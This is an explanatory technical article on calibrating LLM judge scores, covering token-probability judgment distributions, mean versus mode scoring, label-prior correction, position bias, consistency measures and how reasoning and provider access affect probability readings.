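# Calibrating LLM judge scores with token probabilities and batch calibration

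## How a language model judges responses, and what "calibration" means here

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess responses to a request, either by scoring one response or by choosing the better of two. The responses may come from other models or from people. Researchers turned to LLM judges mainly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. It found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, excluding ties, about as often as people agreed with one another.

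When a language model judges a response, it writes a verdict and also assigns a probability to every verdict it could have given. Anyone with access to those probabilities can read and correct them. Such corrections might bring the verdicts closer to what people prefer, make the judge more consistent, or make its confidence more accurate. These are separate effects that are easy to confuse.

### Scoring one response or choosing between two

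In pointwise scoring the judge sees a user prompt (the request that someone wants answered) and a single response, and gives a number. The judge instruction, which tells the model what to assess and how to answer, can be as short as this:

> Rate the response below for helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. Answer only with a whole number from 1 to 9.

In pairwise comparison the judge sees the user prompt with two responses, labelled A and B:

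> Two assistants answered the question below. Decide which answer is better, regardless of length or position. Reply only with A or B.

Zheng and colleagues used longer instructions. They asked the judge to explain its verdict briefly before giving it. In the pairwise version, they also allowed a tie and told the judge to disregard the responses' order and length and the assistants' names. All three judges they tested still showed strong position bias, a preference for the response in one position whatever its quality.

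Ranking 20 responses to one prompt takes 20 separate scores, or 190 comparisons if the judge compares every pair. But a judge that scores responses separately can miss a small difference that it would catch in a direct comparison. Either set-up can produce a preference label, which records that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. With separate scores, the response with the higher score is labeled as better. In a hybrid set-up, the judge sees both responses together and scores each.

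### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose a judge has read two responses and its next token will be the verdict. In a vocabulary simplified from many thousands of tokens to three, its logits are 3 for "A", 2 for "B" and 0 for a stray token. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5, so the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. The stray token is not an allowed verdict, so we drop it and rescale the other two to get 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. These two numbers are the judgment distribution. In pointwise scoring, it would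 have nine entries, one for each score from 1 to 9.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Here that is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The log-odds also equal the difference between the two logits, because the sum that softmax divides by cancels out. At zero, A and B are equally likely, and −1 favours B as strongly as +1 favours A. The formula p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), where L is the log-odds, converts them back to a probability.

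The text output omits most of the information in the judge's probability distribution, since a judge prints the same "A" at a probability of 0.51 as at 0.99. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that using the whole distribution usually matches preference labels better than taking the top verdict alone.

### Why a tilt in the verdicts matters

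Developers use preference labels to train models as well as to compare them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. A developer collects pairs of responses, with a preference label on each pair, and uses them to train a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The labels came from people at first, but they can now also come from automated sources, including language-model judgments (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

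The standard training objective assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

p(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. This is a softmax over two items, so the difference in reward is a log-odds, and a constant error in the log-odds behind the labels can turn into a constant error in reward.

Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, and a developer always puts one particular model's responses first. If the labels follow the judge's probabilities and the reward model can recognise that model's style, the best fit gives the style an extra 0.5 of reward solely because of position. If the developer had shuffled the order, position would have carried no information about the response, and the same bias would mostly have weakened the labels. Shuffling doesn't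 correct a preference for long answers, because a response has the same length in either position.

This follows from the form of the objective, but how much of a judge's bias survives into a trained model is an empirical question, and Wang and colleagues did not study training. Better labels on a benchmark also may not lead to a better final model. Malik and colleagues found that picking the top-scoring reward model does not guarantee the best result after reinforcement learning, since the outcome also depends on whether the reward model and the model being trained share a lineage.

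### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has two meanings in the literature. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) compares it to zeroing a measuring device before using it. A language model may favour one label regardless of the input. This tendency is called its label prior, and calibrating the model means estimating and removing it. *Batch Calibration* (2023) uses the word in the same way. The other meaning comes from forecasting, where probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so people should agree with about 80% of the verdicts given with probability 0.8. From here on, "label-prior correction" refers to the first meaning and "probability calibration" to the second.

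The two kinds of calibration affect a verdict differently. Take the judge above, with log-odds of 1 in favour of A. If its label prior contributes 1.4 in favour of A, subtracting the prior leaves −0.4, and the verdict flips to B with probability 0.60. If the judge is merely overconfident, a developer might halve its log-odds to 0.5, which keeps the verdict at A but lowers its probability from 0.73 to 0.62. Shrinking or stretching the log-odds between two verdicts never changes which one is ahead, so it cannot change how often a single judge's top verdict agrees with people. Subtracting a constant can raise or lower that agreement.

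A judge can have either property without the other. Imagine 100 pairs in random order, with people preferring A in half of them. A judge names A 50 times and B 50 times, each time with probability 0.99, and it picks the same response when their order is swapped, so it has no label prior. But people agree with only 70 of its 100 verdicts, so its probabilities are far too high.

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs with the stronger model's response always first, as A, and people prefer A in 70 of them. The second judge ignores the responses and gives A a probability of 0.7 on every pair. That probability exactly matches how often people prefer A, but it comes entirely from the judge's label prior. If the developer swaps the order of every pair, the judge still gives A 0.7, while people now prefer A in only 30.

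So whether a judge's probabilities are calibrated depends on the set of pairs it is tested on. If the set contains every pair in both orders, people prefer A exactly half the time, and a calibrated judge must give A an average probability of 0.5. Any other average on such a set is a sign of miscalibration, but an average of 0.5 doesn't show that the judge is calibrated. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this connection between bias and calibration by treating position bias, length bias and favouritism towards a judge's own model family as miscalibration within groups of pairs. A judge may match the frequencies overall while being overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones.

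### The measures

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's label matches the reference label. Wang and colleagues give 1 point for the right winner, half a point for a tie and none for the wrong winner, so 6 right, 2 ties and 2 wrong out of 10 make 70%. A judge that calls everything a tie gets 50%, as does one that guesses. Other papers count differently, and the choice greatly affects the result. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with human experts 66% of the time when a tie was a third possible answer, and 85% of the time without ties. Lambert and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable agreement on some older preference datasets is 60 to 70%, because the people who labelled them disagreed with one another.

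Agreement takes no account of confidence. Mean squared error does: it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the judge's probability that the first response is better and y is 1 if people preferred it and 0 if they did not. With labels of 0 and 1 this is the same thing as the Brier score from weather forecasting. If people prefer the first response with probability q, the expected error works out as

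(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. The judge therefore does best by giving the true probability, whereas agreement rewards it for naming a winner whenever q is over one half.

The two imaginary judges both agree with people on 70 pairs out of 100. The overconfident judge has a mean squared error of 0.29, and the judge that ignores the responses has 0.21. Always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. On those pairs, mean squared error reveals the overconfidence but does not reveal the label prior at all. It also measures more than calibration, since it falls when a judge gets better at telling good responses from bad.

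For pointwise scores there may be no pairs to count. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) accordingly splits its tests in two: on pairwise benchmarks it checks whether the preferred response gets the higher score, and on single-rating benchmarks it correlates the judge's scores with ratings from people or from GPT-4. (A high correlation with GPT-4 is agreement with another judge.) A common choice for this is Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. Without ties it is

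ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses. If people and the judge rank four responses identically, ρ is 1, even if the judge's scores all run three points too high. If the judge swaps the middle two, ρ is 0.8.

The last measure is consistency under swapping. *LLMAdBench* (2026) has a precise definition: after the two responses change places, a verdict of A must become B, B must become A, and a tie must stay a tie. The plain share of consistent pairs can flatter a judge, because some verdicts would match by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

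κ = (P − E) / (1 − E).

P is the observed share of matching labels, and E is the share expected by chance given how often each label occurs overall. The statistic was designed for panels of raters, but when testing swapped order, the two raters are the same judge's two runs, with each verdict translated back to the response it picked. If 80 of 100 pairs match and each response wins half the time, E is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. A judge that always answers A picks a different response in each run, so its kappa is −1.

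### Why consistency is not agreement with people

A judge that always picks the longer response, or always picks the worse one, is perfectly consistent when the order of the responses is swapped. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the instruction, but warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy.

A judge can become more consistent without agreeing more often with human labels. Suppose a judge that cannot call ties sees each pair in both orders. If its choice flips, it matches the human label in only one order, so the pair counts as half an agreement. If c is the share of consistent pairs and a is the agreement rate on those pairs, overall agreement is ca + (1 − c)/2. With c at 0.65 and a at 0.85, that is about 73%. Deciding each flipped pair with one coin toss and using the result for both orders would raise consistency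 to 100% but leave expected agreement at 73%. Greater consistency improves agreement only if the newly consistent pairs match the human label more than half the time.

Consistent answers to the same question in the same order are even weaker evidence, since a judge that always answers A is also consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of consistency from agreement between different judges, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge can score above 0.95 on test-retest reliability and still have severe position bias.

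### RewardBench and MT-Bench

RewardBench, one of two datasets that recur in the results, has 2,985 user prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The prompts cover ordinary chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues had no human preference data for most of the dataset, so they built those pairs semi-automatically, for instance by pairing working code with buggy code, and then checked them by hand.

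MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, with responses from six models. Its human labels are about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students.

Wang and colleagues describe both datasets as human-annotated, but a high score on RewardBench mostly reflects agreement with an answer key that people have checked. MT-Bench is closer to human preference, but they measure agreement only on the 1,132 of 1,814 response pairs where the human votes were unanimous. This excludes the pairs people found hardest to judge, so their MT-Bench percentages are probably higher than they would be on the full set.

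## Reading the verdict from the probabilities instead of the text

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic were already taking preference labels from token probabilities in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They showed a model a conversation with two possible responses, marked (A) and (B), and asked which one better followed a written principle. They used the probabilities of the two letters as the label, so a preference model could learn, for example, that A was better with probability 0.6. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google labelled pairs in a similar way in *RLAIF* (2023). For scoring single responses, Liu, Iter and colleagues proposed the probability-weighted average in *G-Eval* (2023), partly because whole-number scores left many responses tied. Wang and colleagues point out that neither *RLAIF* nor *G-Eval* compared the average with simply taking the most probable score.

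### From token probabilities to a judgment distribution

The first step is to fix the allowed verdicts and get the judge to give one immediately. Telling the judge to answer only with a number does not always work, because it may still open with "Sure" or "The response". Where Wang and colleagues ran the model themselves, they started its reply for it with text such as "Rating A:", so that a score was the natural next token. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (*Prompting from the bench*, 2025) gave models the cue "Final answer is:" for the same reason when asking them to interpret insurance contracts.

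Each verdict should also be a single token. Some models split the number 10 into a "1" and a "0", so on a scale of 1 to 10 the probability of "1" combines the probabilities of the worst and best scores. A scale of 1 to 9 avoids the problem.

A judge may rarely use a verdict that it is allowed to give. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the judge was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. It could answer A or B, or C if the two texts were about equally good, and it answered C in 0.3% of calls.

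Next, the developer collects the token probabilities at the position where the verdict appears. An open model gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but a commercial interface may return only those of the most probable tokens. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the top five because of a limit in OpenAI's interface, while Wang and colleagues had the top 20.

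If the judge writes more than a bare verdict, the developer has to find the verdict's position in the output. Wang and colleagues first looked for the format they had requested. If it was missing, they used the last position where the allowed verdicts together had more than half the probability. If no position qualified, they recorded a score of 1, or a tie in a pairwise choice. This keeps every pair in the test, but in pointwise scoring a formatting failure gets the lowest possible score.

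The third step merges variants of the same answer. A model's vocabulary may contain "Yes", "yes" and "YES" as separate tokens, or a "7" with and without a space before it. Purushothama and colleagues added the probabilities of differently capitalised answers, and Chen and colleagues also merged synonyms. Merging can change the top verdict. If "8" has a probability of 0.35 and two versions of "7" have 0.30 and 0.12, the most probable token is "8" but the most probable score is 7, with a total of 0.42. The developer must add the probabilities, not their logarithms.

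Some probability falls on tokens that are not verdicts, or on verdicts that the interface did not return. Chen and colleagues call the probability beyond the top five tokens negligible, often less than one in a million per token. Ignoring it is reasonable for a choice among a few labels but not for a long scale. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a score from 1 to 99 without written reasoning, the scores among the top 20 tokens held only 88% of the probability on RewardBench and 90% on MT-Bench. On a short scale, a large remainder may mean that the judge was about to refuse or start explaining instead of giving a verdict.

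The developer then drops any probability outside the allowed verdicts and rescales the verdicts' probabilities to sum to 1. If every verdict is a single token, this is the same as applying softmax to the logits of the allowed verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues did this at temperature 1, so they used the logits unchanged. Dividing the logits by a different temperature would keep the same verdict most probable but could change the average score.

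### Mean and mode

The last step reduces the judgment distribution to one number, such as its mode or mean. The mode is the most probable verdict, which the judge would print if it always chose its top token. The mean is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a judge scores two responses to the same user prompt from 1 to 9, with the spelling variants already merged:

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Other tokens | Mean |
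|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1, before rescaling | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Response 1, rescaled | 0 | 0.105 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.053 | | 7.32 |
| Response 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 6.50 |

Both responses have a mode of 7, so they tie on that measure. Response 1's mean is higher by 0.82. If the developer had forgotten to rescale, Response 1's mean would have been 6.95, because the missing 5% would have counted as a score of zero.

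In a single choice between A and B, the mean and the mode always give the same winner. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the mean is the probability of A, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when A is the more probable verdict. Unlike the mode, the mean also shows how strong the preference is, which matters for soft labels and for combining several readings.

In the hybrid set-up, the judge scores both responses in one reply and writes the first score before the second, so the distribution of the second depends on the first. To get the full joint distribution, a developer would have to insert each possible first score in turn and read the distribution of the second each time. Wang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the judge's top choice for the first score and reading the distribution of the second given that choice.

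### How much the mean adds

Wang and colleagues compared the mean and mode on four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained for evaluation. Each judge scored single responses, scored two responses together and chose between two responses, both with and without written reasoning. This gave 120 comparisons across the four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench. The mean agreed with the reference labels more often than the mode in 92 of them.

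When the judge scored one response at a time without reasoning first, the mean did better for all four judges on both benchmarks. These are the agreement rates in percent:

| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
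| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

The three small models gained roughly 7 to 10 points, while GPT-4o gained 3 or 4. With the mean, Llama and Prometheus nearly matched GPT-4o on MT-Bench but remained far behind it on RewardBench.

When GPT-4o chose between two responses, using the mean instead of the mode raised agreement only from 89.7 to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 85.6 to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Both methods pick the same winner in a single two-way choice, but the judge saw each pair in both orders, and the methods combined the results differently. The mean combined the two sets of probabilities before picking a winner, whereas the mode picked a winner in each order and called a split a tie. When GPT-4o scored both responses in one reply, the gain was smaller, from 87.4 to 87.6%. When it ranked whole lists of responses, the mean and mode stayed within a point of each other.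 The smaller judges often changed their pairwise choice with the order, so combining the probabilities could matter far more for them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus rose from 51.5 to 75.4% and Mistral from 51.5 to 73.5% when they wrote out their reasoning, but Prometheus fell from 43.0 to 33.4% when it did not.

The mean also reduced the squared error of the judge's predictions. To turn two score distributions into a prediction, Wang and colleagues used

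E(D) / (E|D| + σ(D)),

where D is the difference between the two scores, E is the expected value and σ is the standard deviation. The result runs from −1 to 1, and they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. It moves towards 0.5 as the judge becomes less certain. In the example, it gives Response 1 about 0.70. For single-response scoring without reasoning, GPT-4o's error on MT-Bench fell from 0.145 with the mode to 0.097 with the mean, and Llama's from 0.142 to 0.104.

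Part of that improvement comes from the mean's finer scale more than from better judgment. The mode can predict only 0, 0.5 or 1, so it receives the maximum penalty whenever it picks the wrong winner. The mean can express a slight preference, which is penalized less when it is wrong.

### Why ties account for the gain

Suppose the mode ties on a share t of pairs, earning half a point for each, and the mean picks the right response in a share m of those. If the two methods do equally well on all other pairs, switching to the mean raises agreement by

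t × (m − 0.5).

Wang and colleagues report both quantities for GPT-4o and Llama, which makes it possible to check the prediction against the gains for single-response scoring without reasoning:

| Judge and benchmark | Mode ties | Mean is right on those pairs | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 17% | 72% | 3.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 35% | 69% | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |
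| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 21% | 62% | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 45% | 71% | 9.5 points | 9.6 points |

Ties account for more than 90% of the mean's gain over the mode in every row. On pairs where the mode doesn't produce a tie, the mean is more accurate by only 0.1 to 0.2 points in three of the four rows and by 1 point for Llama on MT-Bench. Rounding in the published figures can explain most of the remaining difference.

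So using the mean rarely corrects a wrong verdict. It mainly replaces ties with guesses that are right about two-thirds of the time, so it helps little when a judge seldom ties, as with GPT-4o's pairwise choices.

The same formula predicts a loss when m is below one half, and such losses do occur. On RewardBench's tricky chat prompts, where the worse response often looks better on the surface, the mean beat the mode in only 6 of 18 comparisons for the three smaller judges. The contrast is clearest in Mistral's pairwise choices without reasoning, where the mean raised agreement from 51.5 to 81.7% in ordinary chat but lowered it from 46.2 to 36.3% in tricky chat. Reading the probabilities revealed the judge's preference, which was usually wrong on the tricky pairs.

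These tests also favour a method that never ties, because the reference labels used to calculate agreement contain no ties. If a developer's data include many pairs of responses of equal quality, the mean scores will still differ for nearly all of them, often by a hundredth of a point. The developer can set a minimum gap or use soft labels to avoid treating such a small difference as a clear preference.

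### Finer scales and risk-averse scores

With the mode, a finer scale did not reliably reduce ties, and it did not improve agreement. When Wang and colleagues repeated the single-response test with scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's ties on RewardBench rose from 17 to 20%, and its agreement fell from 84.0 to 81.7%. Llama's ties fell from 35 to 24%, but its agreement stayed at about 72%.

Judges favour round numbers, which can make the mode of their scores unstable. On MT-Bench, when GPT-4o reasoned before scoring, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and the numbers immediately next to them only 0.002. The resulting distribution has many peaks, so a slight shift in probability can move the mode from, say, 75 to 85.

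The mean is more stable than the mode, and Wang and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the judge's underlying scores follow a continuous distribution and the scale rounds them to whole numbers. Rounding moves each score by at most half a point, so it moves the mean by no more than that. A similar bound holds for the median and other percentiles. The mode has no such bound, because a tall, narrow peak can contain less total probability than a lower, broader hump elsewhere.

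Developers who need whole-number scores can round the mean. Rounding still produced ties in 16% of GPT-4o's RewardBench comparisons on the 9-point scale, but in only 3% on the 99-point scale. Moving to the finer scale raised the rounded mean's agreement from 85.2 to 86.5% for GPT-4o and from 75.0 to 78.5% for Llama. The unrounded mean had no ties to remove and gained nothing from the finer scale. Its agreement fell from 88.0 to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama. The 12% of probability missing from GPT-4o's top 20 tokens may have contributed to the fall. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also favours a fairly coarse scale, having found that people and LLM judges matched most closely on scores from 0 to 5.

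Wang and colleagues also tried scores that penalise a response for the chance that it is bad. Their risk-averse mean subtracts the lower semi-deviation,

σ₋ = √E[max(μ − X, 0)²],

where X is the score and μ is its mean. Only scores below the mean contribute. In the example, the penalty is 0.48 for Response 1 and 0.56 for Response 2, so the gap between them grows from 0.82 to 0.89.

The benefit was small. On RewardBench, agreement rose from 88.0 to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3 to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.1. A cruder rule gives each response its first-percentile score, so that even a 1% chance of a low score counts against it. For Llama on MT-Bench, this rule reached 79.2%, compared with 71.9% for the mode and 81.5% for the ordinary mean. Penalizing possible low scores helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from using the distribution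 at all.

### Tests on newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other three judges are small. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model that they used to label preference data. The model scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, without written reasoning, and they averaged the four scores. On RewardBench 2, where a judge usually has to find the best of four responses, the mean of the judgment distribution scored 0.744 and the top digit 0.698. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with human preference labels, agreement was 62.7% with the mean and 60.4% with the top digit, but the correlation with human annotations was slightly lower with the mean, at 0.67 against 0.70.

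A further test in the same work does not clearly support the mean. On 60,829 pairs from the preference dataset UltraFeedback, the mean scored the preferred response strictly higher 76.7% of the time and never tied. When the judge wrote out a whole number instead, the preferred response scored higher 75.4% of the time and tied another 14.7%. If each tie counted as half a win instead of nothing, the written scores would lead by 82.7% to 76.7%. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the mean favored the wrong response in most of the tied pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the AlpacaEval result.

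Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters whether a response met a single criterion, Yes or No. They compared the verdict in each judge's text with the verdict given by the sign of the log-odds of Yes against No. The log-odds verdict did better for all four model sizes on both datasets. On the general-purpose dataset, using it raised accuracy from 0.518 to 0.766 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 0.888 to 0.907 for the largest.

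These gains cannot come from the mean, since there are only two verdicts. They more likely arise because Xie and colleagues treated replies that their program could not parse as invalid, whereas the log-odds always give an answer. After they fine-tuned the judges to write verdicts in the right format, the log-odds did worse in three of the eight cases. The labels in this test also came from GPT-4o, although the researchers' own decisions on a sample of 100 responses matched them 90.9% of the time, weighted by the importance of each criterion.

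The judge model's internal activations contained information about a response that its verdict probabilities did not capture. Xie and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on these activations. On science questions, it scored 0.835 with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.449 for the log-odds. Unlike reading the probabilities, training the classifier requires labelled examples.

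### One reading or many samples

A developer can also estimate the mean by sampling a score several times and averaging. G-Eval drew 20 samples for each score from GPT-4, which did not return token probabilities at the time. If the judge outputs only a verdict, each sample comes from the judgment distribution, and the average of many samples approaches the mean that a single reading of the token probabilities gives directly.

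In the worked example, the true gap between the means is 0.82. If the developer samples one score for each response, Response 1 wins 60% of the time, ties 32% and loses 8%. The standard error of the gap is about 1.04 with one sample per response, 0.37 with eight and 0.23 with 20. Halving the noise takes four times as many samples. Calculating the means directly from the probabilities avoids sampling noise.

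Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect of averaging several sampled scores on RewardBench 2. They asked each judge for a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 found the best of four responses 71.7% of the time with one sample per response and 81.5% with eight, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72.3% to 82.7%. Three samples gave about 70% of the gain.

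Ties also seem to affect this result. GPT-5.4's ties fell from 20.4% with one sample to 4.5% with eight, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as wrong. If each tie had been between the right response and one other, breaking ties at random would have added about 10 points to the single-sample result and only 2 to the eight-sample result. How much of the 9.8-point gain would remain under random tie-breaking depends on how often the right response was among those tied.

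Eight samples from GPT-5.4 cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the input once. This implies that the written output made up about 57% of the cost of a single call. With the same input and prices, a one-token verdict would cost a little over 40% as much as one explained score and about a twelfth as much as eight of them.

Reading the probabilities once cannot fully replace averaging sampled scores when the judge explains itself first, because the probabilities depend on that one explanation, while the average covers a different explanation from each sample. Even without an explanation, sampling works better than printing the top score. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that combining five sampled scores brought the judge closer to human scores, and it recommends averaging direct scores as a good balance of cost and performance.

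Setting the temperature to 0, so that the judge always picks its top token, does not remove all the noise. Lail and Markham still gained 4.6 points by averaging eight outputs at that setting, probably because small rounding differences in the hardware changed the text from call to call. The same differences affect the logits, so a probability reading from a hosted model may also vary slightly between calls.

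## When the judge reasons first or its probabilities are hidden

When a judge explains its reasoning before answering, that reasoning usually determines the verdict. If it has just written that response A is correct and response B contains an arithmetic error, its verdict will almost certainly be "A". *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured this in a judge that was required to reason first. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. The judge could also answer that the evidence conflicted, but in 57 cases where it wrongly picked a side instead, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens.

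Written reasoning may not be the only cause. When the same researchers made the judge answer with a single letter, the other verdict letters still had probabilities below one in ten billion. *VERDI* (2026) found that when judges answered in JSON, 99.4 to 100% of the probabilities were above 0.999, which makes them useless as a measure of confidence.

### One argument or the average over many

The probability of A after reasoning depends on the particular argument that the judge happened to write. Call the judge's input x and the argument z. The probability that the judge ends up choosing A, before anyone knows which argument it will write, is

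p(A | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(A | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the arguments it might write.

Suppose a judge argues for response A 60% of the time and then gives A a probability of 0.99. The other 40% of the time, it argues for B and then gives A a probability of 0.02. The average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. The judge is close to undecided, but any single run gives a probability near 0 or 1. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the verdict is 0.24, and on average only 0.014 of that remains once the argument is fixed. So a probability read after the reasoning captures about 6% of the judge's uncertainty. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help, since the judge then tends to write the same argument each time.

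This also matters when correcting a label prior. Suppose the prior adds 1.4 to the log-odds of A. After an argument for A, the log-odds are 4.6, and subtracting 1.4 leaves A far ahead. The log-odds of the averaged probability are 0.41, so the same subtraction flips the verdict to B. If the prior affects which argument the judge writes, a correction at the last token doesn't undo that effect. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes contextual and batch calibration as inapplicable to reasoning judges, because both methods work on the logits of a single token. In principle, a developer could still apply them to label probabilities averaged over many sampled arguments, since averaging again gives one probability per label.

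The probability a judge gives when it answers immediately is a different quantity from either of these. The immediate distribution may be spread out because the judge has not worked through the problem, and doing so might rightly remove the uncertainty. Only testing can therefore show whether the sharper distribution after reasoning is better or worse.

### Short explanations in older judges

Wang and colleagues ran their four judges with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. For GPT-4o scoring single responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the judgment distribution was 0.82 points on the 9-point scale without an explanation and 0.31 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48. The standard deviation was smaller with an explanation in every setting they measured for these two models.

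When the judges gave scores and the mean was used to read them, skipping the explanation produced higher agreement in 30 of 40 cases. The result reversed when small judges had to choose between two responses. This is how much agreement changed, in percentage points, when the explanation was removed:

| Judge | Scoring one response, RewardBench | Scoring one response, MT-Bench | Choosing between two, RewardBench | Choosing between two, MT-Bench |
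|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.6 | −0.4 | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.6 | +2.8 | −5.6 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +8.3 | +11.4 | −4.8 | −8.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | +10.6 | +9.5 | −20.9 | −42.0 |

The lost spread seems to explain part of the first result. On RewardBench, removing the explanation from single-response scoring raised agreement by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode, which doesn't use the spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because comparing two responses in one step is too hard for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses in information.

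Small judges can avoid this by giving each response a score in the same reply, which acts as a short intermediate step. All three small models did better with scores and no explanation than when they explained and then chose. Llama reached 76.8% on RewardBench with scores and 74.2% with an explanation first, and Mistral reached 71.0% and 63.9%. A developer who also wants a readable explanation can ask for it after the verdict, though the judge will then be generating a justification for an answer it has already given.

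Agreement and confidence need separate tests, as GPT-4o's pairwise choices show. On MT-Bench, it agreed with people slightly more often when it wrote an explanation first, but its squared error was always lower without one. Explanations also made severe position bias more common.

Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per setting. They compared an immediate answer with one given after a single explanation, and did not test averaging over many explanations. Their judges also predate models trained to reason at length, so the 30-of-40 result is weak evidence about those models.

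### Models trained to reason

In newer tests, judges that reason first mostly do better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can run with their trained "thinking" on or off. Judges were more accurate on RewardBench with thinking on, and giving the non-thinking judges better prompts did not close the gap. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, the averages were 84.45 with thinking and 75.57 without.

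The advantage of reasoning first appears to shrink in larger models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three judging benchmarks. Larger judges had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without reasoning. The paper scored the choice that each judge named, so it doesn't show how the non-reasoning judges would have done if their probabilities had been combined across both orders. Wang and colleagues found that combining them this way gave most of the benefit in pairwise choices.

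*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured consistency instead. On its harder set of comparisons, removing the explanation made Qwen3-30B 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models stayed stable or improved slightly. On the easier set, most judges became less consistent, including many strong ones. These results don't show whether the judges also agreed less with people.

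Some models always reason before giving a verdict, even if the developer doesn't want them to. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small judges 10 tokens for a quick verdict, and the models that always reason ran out before reaching one.

### Which providers return token probabilities

Access to the probabilities of closed models has narrowed, and by late 2026 the strongest ones mostly do not offer it.

OpenAI's October 2026 guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the settings that request token probabilities unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests for token probabilities, according to OpenAI's documentation on reasoning models.

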